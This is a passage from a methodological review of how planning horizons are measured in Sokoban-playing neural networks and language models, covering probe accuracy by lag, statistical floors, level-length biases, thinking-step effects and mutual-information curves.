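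The last detectable advantage also depends on the number of test examples. Suppose there are 100 independent examples at lag 20 but only 50 at lag 50, where the probe gets 45 right and the comparison gets 40. The standard error of that difference, treating the two scores as independent, is √(0.90 × 0.10/50 + 0.80 × 0.20/50), or about 0.07. The difference of 0.10 is only 1.4 standard errors, and the usual standard is about 2. At lag 20 the difference is 3.6 standard errors, so the horizon is 20. With 400 examples at lag 50, the same difference would be 4 standard errors and the horizon would be 50, although the network is the same. With about 12,000 examples, even a score of 0.81 against a floor of 0.80 would pass. A horizon of this kind is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the size of the advantage. (Since both probes answer the same questions, a paired test, which looks at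 the examples where exactly one of them is right, would usually detect smaller differences.)

Examples from the same episode are not independent. If a box will travel along a corridor, the probe will tend to get all the squares right or wrong together, over many consecutive time steps. Researchers should therefore estimate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes. For the box-direction probe on DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% with a margin of 0.1 points, based on 1,000 bootstrap resamples. That margin is for the score over all lags together, and it would be wider for lag 50 alone.

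Setting the horizon at the last lag that passes a test also makes it prone to false positives. If each of 50 lags has a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect two or three to pass even when the activations contain nothing useful, and the horizon would be set at the latest of them. Ending the horizon before the first lag that fails is safer. The two rules agree when accuracy falls steadily but can differ widely when it dips and recovers.

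The corrected score is less reliable where the floor is high, because dividing by 1 − *B* magnifies small errors. At lag 50 in the example, an error of 0.01 in *A* moves *S* by 0.05. Even with 400 independent examples, the 95% interval for *S* would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, too wide to show whether *S* passes 0.50. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. This is true in principle for Sokoban, because the game and the trained agent are both deterministic. But a language model that picks its words partly at random is not fully predictable even from complete knowledge of its activations, so *S* would understate what the probe had found.

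### The 50-step result

Taufeeque and colleagues plotted how often their box-direction probe was right against the number of steps before the move. On DRC(3,3), the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They made the same plot for the ResNet and for DRC(1,1):

| Network | Box moves predicted 50 steps ahead | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | at least 90% | 86.4% |
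| ResNet | about 80% | 84.5% |
| DRC(1,1) | lower than DRC(3,3) throughout | 72.3% or 60% |

The two F1 scores for DRC(1,1) come from the same appendix, 72.3% from the text and 60% from a figure caption. The caption also gives 84% for DRC(3,3), slightly below the 86.4% in the main results, so its scores may come from a different evaluation. The figure plots how F1 changes as the agent gets more time to compute. The 72.3% matches the score of the probe for DRC(3,3)'s own directions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. By either score, box moves are harder to decode from DRC(1,1) than from the other two networks.

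With a threshold of 0.90 on *A*, DRC(3,3)'s horizon is at least 50 steps and the ResNet's is shorter than 50. With a threshold of 0.75, both are at least 50. Whether the two networks differ on this measure therefore depends on the threshold, and the data give no reason to prefer one threshold over the other.

#### Does the curve count false predictions?

The 50-step curve most likely measures recall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's curve as the accuracy with which the probe predicts moves 50 steps "before they occur". If the probe predicts that a box will leave a square and no box ever does, there is no moment to count back from, so the false prediction has no natural place on the curve.

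The code supports the same reading. AlignmentResearch's *Learned Planner*, the public repository for the Sokoban work, lists one script that computes a probe's precision, recall and F1, and another, "measure_plan_recall", that measures only the box-direction probe's recall. But the repository describes the second script as measuring recall "across thinking steps", the extra steps on which the agent computes without moving, so the link to the 50-step curve is an inference.

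Recall does not penalize false predictions. A probe that marked 30 squares, including all 10 real pushes with the right directions, would score 100% at every lag even though two-thirds of its marks were wrong.

The overall F1 gives a rough idea of how many of the probe's predictions are false. If *P*, *R* and *F* are precision, recall and F1, then *P* = *FR*/(2*R* − *F*). With an F1 of 0.864 and a recall of at least 0.90, precision is at most 0.83, so at least one in six of the pushes that the probe predicts would be wrong, either because no box leaves that square or because it leaves in another direction.

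This estimate assumes that recall is at least 90% over the whole test set, not just in the data behind the curve. It also assumes that Taufeeque and colleagues left the "never" answer out of their pooled F1. They probably did, because 86.4% would be an unimpressive score if it were plain accuracy.

The same trade-off complicates the comparison with the ResNet. The two networks are about 10 points apart at lag 50 but only 1.9 points apart in overall F1. The ResNet's plan may fade faster with distance, or its probe may predict pushes less readily, missing more of the distant ones but making fewer false predictions. Precision and recall for each network would show which explanation is right.

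Researchers could include false predictions in the accuracy curve by changing what the probe predicts. If the target is "a box will leave this square between 41 and 50 steps from now", every square has a yes-or-no answer, and a wrong "yes" counts against the probe at that range. This would require the network to represent timing, which it seems to do poorly. A less demanding option is to follow the predicted arrows outward from each box and check whether the box makes the first predicted push, the second, and so on. The lag would then be measured in pushes, and a false arrow would count as an error at its position in the plan.

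#### The missing floor

Taufeeque and colleagues do not report a floor by lag, so we cannot compute *S*(50) from their results. We can still calculate how low the floor must be for *S* to reach a given value. At *A* = 0.90, *S* reaches 0.80 only if the floor is 0.50 or lower, and 0.50 only if the floor is 0.80 or lower. For the ResNet, with *A* = 0.80, *S* reaches 0.50 only if the floor is 0.60 or lower.

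There is little evidence about where the floor lies. A probe that identified every square a box would leave but picked one of the four directions at random would find about 25% of the pushes. A raw-board probe that identified the same squares would do better, because walls rule out many directions. Bush and colleagues report raw-board scores of at most 0.52 for box pushes, but these are macro F1 scores for another agent, averaged over all lags, so they don't estimate recall at lag 50.

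A recall floor also has to account for false predictions. A raw-board probe could have high recall just because it predicts pushes freely, and its recall would be near zero if it almost always predicted "never". For a fair comparison, researchers would adjust the raw-board probe and the probe on the agent's activations until both made the same number of false predictions per board, then compare their recall at each lag.

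Without such a floor, the 50-step result shows only that a small probe, given DRC(3,3)'s activations and the relevant locations, can recover most of the box moves the agent makes 50 steps later. It is still unclear how much of this depends on the network's own computation, and how much the result is affected by including only episodes long enough to contribute at that lag.

### What the comparison of networks shows

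Even though the ResNet has no memory between steps, its score at lag 50 is 80%, not far below the recurrent agent's. But it solves far fewer of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the two networks store their long-term plans in a similar way, but that the ResNet is worse at making correct plans.

That is a plausible reading, because the labels come from each network's own behaviour. The probe is scored as correct when it predicts what the ResNet will do, even if the ResNet is about to push a box into a corner. The horizon therefore measures how far a plan extends but not how good it is, and an agent with a long, settled plan can have the same decodable horizon whether the plan is correct or mistaken.

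The ResNet also shows that a long decodable horizon does not require memory. Its probe's scores do not improve as an episode goes on. For a prediction made at step 0 to match a push at step 50, the network has to keep choosing moves that fit its first plan, even though it keeps no record of it. The network may solve most of the level the same way at every step. Or the level may allow few sensible ways to push the boxes, in which case the probe may be decoding facts about the puzzle that any competent player would act on.

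A test across networks would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could run the ResNet and DRC(3,3) on the same levels and measure how well a probe that reads DRC(3,3)'s activations at the start of each level predicts the ResNet's pushes. If the probe predicted them almost as well as it predicts DRC(3,3)'s own, most of the decoded information would be about the solution that the level forces on both networks. If its accuracy dropped sharply on levels where the two networks behave differently, the probe would be reading something specific to DRC(3,3).

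Measured accuracy also falls when the agent changes its plan, even if the new plan is better. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate, the box-direction probe on DRC(3,3) at first predicts that the fourth box will go down and then right, but the agent later moves it another way. The early prediction counts as an error, although the probe may have correctly decoded the agent's plan at that moment. Low accuracy at long lags can therefore mean that the network had no plan that far ahead, had one that the probe could not decode, or had one and later revised it.

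The curve also measures accuracy one push at a time. Suppose a solution has 15 pushes and a probe predicts each with 90% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right 21% of the time, compared with 3.5% at 80% accuracy. Errors probably cluster within levels, so the real figures should be higher and closer together, but a small difference in accuracy per push can still mean a large difference in how often the probe decodes a complete route. This may partly explain why the difference in F1 is small while the difference in levels solved is large.

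A fixed threshold also fails to distinguish a curve that is lower by the same amount at every lag from one that falls faster. If one subtracts 0.05 from every *A* in the worked example, the horizon for *A* ≥ 0.90 drops from 50 to 5, although the curve is exactly as flat as before. This matters for DRC(1,1), because Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from its curve that the network is limited to short-term planning. They write in the caption that the curve follows a similar trend to that of DRC(3,3) and is lower overall, but in the text that the probe is good at short-term moves and worse at long-term ones. To support a claim about short-term planning, a study should report how much *A* falls between short and long lags, as well as the lag at which the curve crosses a threshold.

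The comparison also varies several things at once. The probes for DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) were scored on medium validation levels, and the DRC(3,3) probe was trained on hard levels. The activations for the ResNet's probe came from 1,000 medium training levels. That probe takes in over five times as many values per square as the DRC(3,3) probe. DRC(1,1) has only one layer and, at 0.99 million parameters, is the smallest of the networks. A single probe also has to decode both nearby and distant moves, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues later found that DRC(3,3) stores them partly in separate memory channels.

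Differences in skill are easier to control. DRC(3,3) solved 48% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 67% after 500 million, so a version from between those points should match the ResNet's final 59%. AlignmentResearch has published the saved versions of all three networks. If the matched DRC(3,3) still had a higher curve than the ResNet, the difference would come from the architecture or the probe rather than skill. If the two curves were the same, the decodable horizon might simply depend on skill.

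In the results so far, DRC(3,3) ranks first, the ResNet second and DRC(1,1) third, both by F1 and by levels solved. But three networks that differ in so many ways are too few to show that a longer horizon makes an agent better at Sokoban.

### Measuring shared information instead of accuracy

*Internal Planning in Language Models* uses mutual information instead of a probe to produce a different kind of curve. ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*.

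The researchers take a text of *T* tokens and collect the model's activations for the whole text from every layer except the last. They then let the model continue writing and collect its final-layer activations at each new position. The final-layer activations at position *T* + *τ* determine the probabilities for the following token, so *τ* = 0 corresponds to a lag of one token and *τ* = 10 to a lag of eleven.

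These activations contain far too many numbers to compare directly. In one task, the activations for the initial text average 135,168 numbers. The researchers therefore train two compressors, both vector-quantised variational autoencoders. In each, an encoder turns the activations into a short vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from that entry. The codebook has 256 entries for the initial text and 64 for each later position. Each compressor is trained only to reconstruct its own input, so neither learns to predict the other's code.

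The last step is to count how often each pair of codes occurs together. If *Z* is the code for the initial text and *W* the code for a later position, their mutual information is

*I*(*Z*; *W*) = Σ *p*(*z*, *w*) log [*p*(*z*, *w*) / (*p*(*z*) *p*(*w*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the codes are independent, and with a codebook of 64 it can't exceed log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The researchers therefore compare only the shapes of the scaled curves.

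The method was tested on artificial data with known mutual information. Small codebooks gave inaccurate values but ranked the cases correctly, and larger codebooks gave values closer to the true ones.

The main experiments used models with the same design as the smallest GPT-3, trained on two kinds of task. In the grammar task, the model continues sequences that follow artificial rules. The shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about one-fifth of that by *τ* = 10. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid fall. In the path-finding task, the model reads a shuffled list of connections and writes a route from a start node to a goal. The shared information stayed high along the route. On the shorter routes, which have two unknown nodes, the initial activations shared more information with the second unknown node than with the first. The researchers suggest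 that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

They conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. The path-finding result does not establish a long horizon in absolute terms, because even the longer routes have only four unknown nodes, too few to show where the curve would fall. Training the models to predict several tokens at once changed the curves only slightly.

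A fall in mutual information is also not comparable with a fall in accuracy. If two binary codes, each with equally common values, match 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits. If they match 69% of the time, they share about 0.11 bits, one-fifth as much, but the match rate is still 19 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. A horizon set at half the maximum mutual information could be much shorter than one set at 90% accuracy, or longer, depending on the task.

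Mutual information solves one problem with raw probe scores. If the future event is always the same, a probe predicts it perfectly even though the activations contain no information about it, but the mutual information is zero. A floor also handles this case, because the comparison probe would be perfect too, so the real one could show no advantage. On the grammar task, two-layer probes for future tokens clearly beat chance only for the next token, so a horizon based on them would be one token. The mutual information, however, declined gradually over the first ten tokens.

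The method still needs its own floor, because the opening of a text is related to what comes later whether or not the model has planned anything. In path-finding, a model that worked out each node only on reaching it would still choose nodes that depended on the list of connections, so its activations for that list could share information with every later choice. Compression makes this less likely to dominate, since 256 codes can't record a whole list, but it doesn't rule it out. The researchers say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

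Another of their experiments includes something close to a floor. Each path-finding problem has two correct routes and at least one decoy, a route of the same length that leads elsewhere. When the model wrote one correct route, the researchers measured how much information its initial activations shared with the other correct route and with a decoy. All of these routes appear in the list the model reads, so merely storing the list would not favour the correct one. For standard next-token training, the ratio of information shared with the correct route to information shared with the decoy was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on long ones. The initial activations therefore contained more information about the correct route, but the advantage was much smaller when the route was longer. The normalised horizon curves alone would not have shown this.

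## How level difficulty changes the estimate

No probe can find a 50-step horizon on a level that the agent solves in 30 steps, because the agent makes no moves that late. At step *t* of an episode that lasts *L* steps, the largest possible lag is *L* − *t*. Taufeeque and colleagues leave the first five steps out of their probe data, so a 30-step solution gives lags of up to about 25. The median solution in Boxoban's easiest training set is 30 steps, so at least half of its levels contribute nothing to a score at lag 50, however far ahead the network plans, unless the agent takes many more steps than it needs. No lag can reach 120, because evaluation episodes are limited to 120 steps.

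### The Boxoban difficulty sets

Boxoban levels are divided into unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Guez and colleagues made the harder sets by selecting levels that progressively better-trained DRC networks could not solve. The easier sets still contain an occasional difficult level. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agents on 900,000 unfiltered levels and evaluated them on 1,000 unfiltered test levels, 50,000 medium validation levels and the roughly 3,400 hard levels.

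A hard level is one that earlier networks of the same kind failed to solve, and it isn't necessarily long. A 25-step level can be hard because of one tempting wrong push near the start, while a longer level can be easy if much of it is walking across open floor. Hard levels may have longer solutions than unfiltered ones, but they also have more traps that force the agent to revise its plan. These two differences can shift the measured horizon in opposite directions.

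Easy levels also hide differences between agents. After 500 million training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels, the same share as the fully trained ResNet did. On medium levels, that version of DRC(3,3) solved 7 percentage points more than the ResNet.

### The levels behind each lag

Because only long episodes contribute at long lags, an accuracy curve does not describe the same levels throughout. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 60 short levels of 30 steps and 40 long levels of 80 steps. The probe is right 80% of the time on the short levels and 92% on the long ones, whatever the lag. (These numbers are invented.)

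| Levels | Lag 10 | Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 short levels | 80% | no data |
| 40 long levels | 92% | 92% |
| All levels together | 84.8% | 92% |

At lag 10, the pooled score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 92% = 84.8%. At lag 50, only the long levels are left, so the score is 92%. The curve rises by about 7 points even though the probe decodes distant moves no better than near ones.

The same effect can hide a real decline or create a false one. If the probe's accuracy on the long levels fell from 92% at lag 10 to 86% at lag 50, the pooled score would still rise from 84.8% to 86%. If accuracy were instead 92% on the short levels and 80% on the long levels at every lag, the pooled score would fall from 87.2% to 80%, and the plan would wrongly seem harder to decode at longer lags.

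The size of the error depends on how the researcher weights the levels. The table weights them equally. Counting every pair of moments 10 steps apart gives more weight to long episodes, because a 30-step episode has 20 such pairs and an 80-step episode has 70. The pooled score at lag 10 is then 88.4%, and the false rise shrinks to less than 4 points. The curve on which DRC(3,3) reaches 90% at 50 steps appears to pool episodes of different lengths, so it could contain a similar error in either direction.

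The simplest remedy is to hold the set of episodes fixed. The researcher picks levels long enough to reach the largest lag and computes every point on the curve using only those levels. It is better to choose them by the length of the optimal solution than by the length of the agent's own episode, which includes any time the agent spent walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm, and released them. A solved episode can't be shorter than the optimal solution, and a failed one runs until the time limit. Every episode on a level with an optimal solution of at least 60 steps would therefore be long enough for a lag of 50, even without its first five steps. The resulting horizon would apply only to long levels.

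A study that pools all its levels can report the number of cases at each lag and draw separate curves for different solution lengths, such as 20 to 40 steps, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80. If these curves are similar at the lags they share, pooling has distorted the estimate only slightly.

Even when every lag is scored on the same episodes, the starting steps differ between lags. In a 60-step episode, only the first 10 steps have a move 50 steps after them, while the first 55 have a move 5 steps after them. Scores at long lags therefore come from the start of the episode, when the agent has had the least time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared the agent's plan during circular walks with its plan at other times. The length and quality of a plan depend heavily on how far the episode has progressed, so they paired each step with the same time step in another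 episode. For an accuracy curve, researchers could read the activations at a single step, such as the sixth, and score predictions of every later move from them.

### Comparing the two main studies

The two main Sokoban studies used different levels, as well as different agents and scores:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels for training the probe | unfiltered training set | hard set |
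| Levels for testing the probe | unfiltered validation set | hard set |
| Length of the agent's training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| What the agent receives | 8 × 8 grid of symbols | 10 × 10 colour image |
| Best score for box directions | 0.95 (macro F1) | 86.4% (pooled F1) |

Hard levels probably lower a probe's score, since the agent fails more of them and has more reason to change its plan. Leaving out the first five steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues do, probably raises the score. Nobody can say which effect is larger without measuring them, so the last row doesn't show that the agent of Bush and colleagues has the clearer plan.

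An overall score also averages over many lags, which tend to be longer in longer episodes. Two moments picked at random from an episode of *L* steps are about *L*/3 steps apart on average, or 10 steps in a 30-step episode and 30 steps in a 90-step one. A high score on unfiltered levels is therefore mainly evidence about how well probes decode steps in the near future.

Bush and colleagues scored their probes on ordinary Boxoban levels. They also built levels by hand, but used those for interventions and for illustrating how plans form. Taufeeque and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple toy levels, most of which don't require long-term planning.

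A fair comparison would test both agents on both sets of levels, using the same kind of probe and the same score. It could also show whether a probe trained on easy levels still works on hard ones. If it did, the network would be representing its plans in much the same way on both, and the difference in scores would be due more to the levels than to the probe.

### Solved and failed levels

Researchers also have to decide how to handle levels the agent fails. Taufeeque and colleagues took their probe data from the hard set and do not mention a rule for excluding failed levels.

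Using only solved levels means the probe predicts moves from a plan that worked, but it probably makes the measured horizon too long for levels in general. It selects levels on which the agent's early plan turned out well, and the plan probably changed least on those levels. It also gives each agent a different test. The ResNet solves fewer medium levels than DRC(3,3), so the levels it solves are probably easier on average. Using only levels that both networks solve gives them the same test, but it removes many of the levels on which their plans differ most.

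Keeping the failed levels distorts the curve differently for each probe. A failed episode lasts for the full 120 steps, and the agent usually spends the end of it walking in circles, so the agent's movements at long lags come disproportionately from failed levels. Box pushes at long lags come mostly from levels that were still solvable late in the episode. The two probes' curves can therefore describe different sets of levels even if both were collected from the same episodes.

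One exception is a medium level on which DRC(3,3) keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, removes it to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. Predicting these pushes many steps ahead would show only that the agent is stuck in a loop.

The decoded plan may also be a bad one. In one of the handcrafted levels, Bush and colleagues' probe at first decoded a route that took a box down into a corridor and along it to a target. The route was short and fully connected, but the agent could not have completed it because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. The box would also have cut the agent off from another box and its target. After a few more ticks, the agent switched to a longer route.

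Researchers could detect such plans by checking each decoded route against the rules of the game. A route is feasible if legal pushes along its arrows take the box to a target, whether or not the agent follows it. The check would have to confirm that the agent can get behind the box before each push, which it could not do on the corridor route. A study could then report the share of feasible routes at each length, separately for solved and failed levels.

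### Levels that need a known depth

Ordinary Boxoban levels can't show how far the network could plan if it had to. In the 8 × 8 play area, a box and a target are at most 14 squares apart, counted horizontally and vertically, although walls can lengthen the route. A 50-step horizon can consist of several fairly short box routes and the walks between them.

Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels of adjustable size. The agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is obvious to a person and gets longer as the board gets larger.

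To run the agent on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the network's output stage, which turns the final layer's memory into an action and accepts only a 10 × 10 board. The recurrent layers apply the same weights at every square, so they work on a board of any size. The replacement uses small probes to predict the next action from each square of the final layer, then combines the predictions using their average, their maximum and the share that are positive. It predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy on medium levels.

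With this change, DRC(3,3) solved every zig-zag level up to 15 × 15, which has five lanes, and none from 16 × 16 upwards. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the way. Each layer can pass information only one square at a time, so a network might fail on a large board just because it had too little time to connect the route. Extra thinking steps would have fixed that, but they made no difference, however many the network received.

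Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, found a likely cause in the same network. They tested it on a level where it has to abandon a wrong turn. The network extends one route from the box and another back from the target, but the route from the target runs into a wall, so the network has to weaken that branch and try the other one. It solved this level on a 20 × 20 board but failed on 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 boards. On the 40 × 40 board, the activations that represent the boxes' routes faded with distance, and the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. This is probably because training on 10 × 10 boards made the weights only as strong as those boards required.

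To test this, they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the recurrent layers' memory by 1.2. The plan then extended much further, and the network solved the 40 × 40 level and zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. At 1.4, however, the plan on the 40 × 40 board got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer abandon a wrong path, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

A toy model shows why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose the signal keeps a fraction *r* of its strength with each square and becomes useless below 5% of its starting value. If this happens after 12 squares, then *r*¹² = 0.05 and *r* is about 0.78. Multiplying *r* by 1.2 gives 0.935, and the signal lasts about 45 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.09, so the signal grows with every square. The real network is more complicated because its activations have upper limits and several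 signals interact, but the model reproduces both the longer reach and the instability.

The limit of 10 to 15 squares is compatible with the 50-step horizon, because the limit applies to one continuous route but the horizon can cover several. A network that represented four routes of 10 squares each could have a decodable horizon of 50 steps or more. An accuracy curve from Boxoban would look the same whether the longest single route the network could plan was 15 squares or 60.

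The network can solve a deep level without planning the whole route in advance. The route through a 15 × 15 zig-zag is much longer than 15 squares, but the network can extend it from both ends and keep extending it as the boxes advance. The largest zig-zag the agent solves is therefore a limit on what it can do over an episode, not its planning horizon. To measure the horizon, researchers would have to probe the activations before the first push and count how many squares of the route the probes can already decode.

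The agent might fail even with a correct plan, because the new output stage gets more than one action in five wrong on medium levels, and a single wrong push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Output errors can't be the main reason the agent originally failed the levels that the stronger weights made solvable, because *Interpreting learned search* used the same kind of output probe before and after changing the weights. The fading on the 40 × 40 board is also visible in the recurrent layers. The output stage could still cause failures on other large levels.

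Board size is harder to separate from depth. At every step, the DRC feeds the average of its activations over the whole board back into its layers. Each square contributes one-sixteenth as much to this average on a 40 × 40 board as on a 10 × 10 board, so the network receives inputs unlike those in its training even if the route is short. The effect of size is also hard to isolate in human-designed levels, because larger levels often have more boxes and are harder in other ways. With the new output stage, DRC(3,3) solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10 × 10, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both.

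Enlarging a zig-zag also lengthens its lanes and adds more of them, which adds turns. The weights that carry a route around a corner are weaker than those that extend it in a straight line, so turns may account for part of the failure. A cleaner test would keep the board size fixed and vary the route's length and number of turns separately. Bush and colleagues did something close to this when they varied the length of a corridor on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, keeping the original output stage. The agent needs thinking time to solve the longest of these levels, but their longest corridor was 14 squares.

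## How computation time changes the estimate

The same probe can decode a short or a long plan from a network on the same board, depending on how long the network has been running. Researchers measure this effect by showing the agent the same observation for several steps without carrying out the moves it chooses. Each of these thinking steps gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks, and a probe can read the activations after every tick. Because the board stays the same, any change in the decoded plan comes from the extra computation.

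A full measurement would give a separate accuracy curve for each amount of computation. If *A*(*k*, *c*) is the probe's accuracy at lag *k* after *c* ticks, a fixed criterion gives a horizon for each value of *c*. Researchers should count the lag from the agent's first move. If they included the thinking steps, the first push would seem further away at the first tick than at the last, even though the board had not changed.

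The two main Sokoban studies report only a single score for each amount of computation, averaged over all lags. Their results therefore show that the decoded plan improves with more computation, but not how the horizon grows.

### Scores over thinking steps

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first 5 steps of 1,000 episodes and applied their one-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose with the number of ticks in all three layers, both for the agent's approach directions and for the directions of box pushes. They treat the probe's output at each tick as the agent's plan at that tick, and take the rise as a sign that the agent searches for a plan step by step.

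Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern with their box-direction probe. Its F1 was low at first and rose quickly. The plan also grew longer over the thinking steps, whether measured by the total length of the connected chains of predicted pushes that start at a box or by the number of squares with a predicted push.

Six thinking steps also raised the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the same figure for showing the network the first observation ten times, so it isn't clear how much thinking produced the gain. The benefit was larger on levels with longer optimal solutions. On levels that the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with six, it had been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This suggests that the extra time helps mainly by preventing a hasty push that makes the level unsolvable.

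DRC(1,1) also improves with more thinking time, and its decoded plans get longer and more accurate. But the extra time did not let it solve levels with longer solutions, whereas it did for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC(1,1) has a limited capacity for planning.

The probes may account for some of the early rise. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the last tick of each step but used them at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs without the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is changing most. If the network stores an unfinished plan in a slightly different form, both sets of probes would partly miss it. Researchers could check this by training a separate probe for each tick.

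### Corridor and Cutoff levels

A rising score does not show that the plan reaches further ahead, so Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent has to account for something a known distance away. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance. A box and a target are at the far end, and another target is at the entrance with a box next to it. The agent starts beside the box at the entrance. Pushing this box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push the box out of the way instead.

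They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many the agent solved with zero to five thinking steps:

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(At this point their text gives the second length as 4, but the corridors they built were 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long.)

Each extra thinking step extends the agent's reach by about four squares. The results cover only four corridor lengths, so any constant rate from about 3 to 6 squares per step would fit them. Longer corridors need more thinking time, which is good evidence that something in the network has to travel along them. If thinking time just made the agent less hasty in general, we would expect the same amount to work for every corridor.

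Probes suggest a possible explanation in several levels with 14-square corridors. After the third tick, the decoded plan was to step straight towards the box and push it onto the target. Over the following steps, a decoded path for the agent grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the decoded plan changed to pushing the box aside. Bush and colleagues present these levels as illustrations and don't report how often the plan changed when the path reached the entrance across all 80 levels.

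They also built 200 "Cutoff" levels with the same kind of trap and corridors of various lengths, in which the agent starts one square further from the box. The agent solved none of them without thinking time and the vast majority with it. It solves 97.3% of ordinary unfiltered test levels, but it fails the Cutoff levels without thinking time because it has to commit itself before its plan has reached the end of the corridor.

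A horizon measured at the agent's first move can therefore be much shorter than one measured on the same level five steps later. Both are valid, because the earlier measurement shows how far ahead the agent has planned by the time it normally acts, and the later one shows how far it can plan with more time.

### Scoring early plans against later behaviour

In all of these probe experiments, the labels come from what the agent does after it has finished thinking, which makes the scores at early ticks hard to interpret. In the 14-square corridor levels, the plan decoded at the third tick is to push the box onto the target, and the agent would do that if it had no thinking time. After five thinking steps, it pushes the box aside instead, so the early prediction counts as an error even though the probe decoded the plan correctly.

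The score would therefore rise for any agent that revises its plan before acting, because later plans have less time left to change. It would rise even if the revisions made the plan worse.

Researchers could avoid this by running each level several times and letting the agent start acting after a different number of thinking steps each time, from zero to five. They could then compare the plan decoded after each number of steps with what the agent does when it starts acting at that point. If the probe scored about the same each time, the extra computation would have changed the plan but not how well the probe could read it. If the scores still rose with more thinking, either the probe had trouble reading early plans or the agent was starting to act with much of its plan still missing.

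To find out whether the plan gets better, researchers would have to compare it with the game instead of the agent's behaviour. They could measure whether the share of feasible routes rises with each tick. Comparing the plan with one optimal solution would be simpler, but many levels have several good solutions and the agent may have chosen a different one.

Thinking time also changes the lags, because the agent walks in fewer circles afterwards. The horizon could then shrink when measured in steps even if the plan covered more pushes, which is another reason to measure the horizon in pushes.

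### Three changes behind one average

Even with suitable labels, an average over all lags can rise for three reasons. The plan may extend further, its first steps may become more accurate, or the network may settle on one of two routes it had represented together. The numbers in this table are invented, and the average weights the three ranges of lag equally.

| State of the plan | Lags 1–10 | Lags 11–30 | Lags 31–50 | Average | Horizon at 0.70 |
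|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before thinking | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Longer plan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50 |
| More accurate near part | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Settled route | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 30 |

Average F1 rises by 0.10 in all three cases, but the horizon grows by 40 steps in one, by 20 in another, and not at all in the third. The published curves of F1 against ticks are consistent with all three.

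The measurements by Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the plan gets longer, since both of their counts rose. But these counts include wrong predictions as well as right ones, and the chain count can jump when two existing pieces join. Suppose the probe decodes four squares of a route leading away from a box and five squares leading to a target, with a one-square gap between them. Only the first four form a chain that starts at the box. When the network fills the gap, the chain grows from 4 squares to 10, although the number of squares with a predicted push rises only from 9 to 10. Plotting the two counts together for individual levels would show how much of the growth comes from joining.

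A gap like this also makes accuracy dip and then recover as the lag increases, because the first and last pushes of the route are decodable while the middle one isn't. If the horizon is defined as ending just before the first lag that fails, the estimate stays short until the gap closes and then jumps to cover the whole route. If it is defined as ending at the last lag that passes, the estimate is long from the start.

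Other data would help to separate the three changes:

- Accuracy at each lag and each tick, on a fixed set of levels, would show which part of the curve rises.
- The number of pushes that the probe gets right from each box before its first mistake would show how far the usable plan extends.
- In levels with two workable routes, the predicted pushes on each route at each tick would show when the network settles. If it is only extending its plan, new predictions appear and few old ones vanish. If it is settling, the predictions on one route vanish and those on the other remain.

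In one of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the plan decoded during the first three ticks sends two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can't reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the plan changes to send the other box to a different target. If the agent then follows the new plan, F1 will have risen because the network assigned the boxes differently, whether or not its plan got longer.

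### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues use the network's weights to explain how the plan grows. DRC(3,3) stores planned pushes in memory channels that each represent a direction. Given a level, it first activates these channels on a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these short pieces of the plan. Each kernel is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that the network applies at every square.

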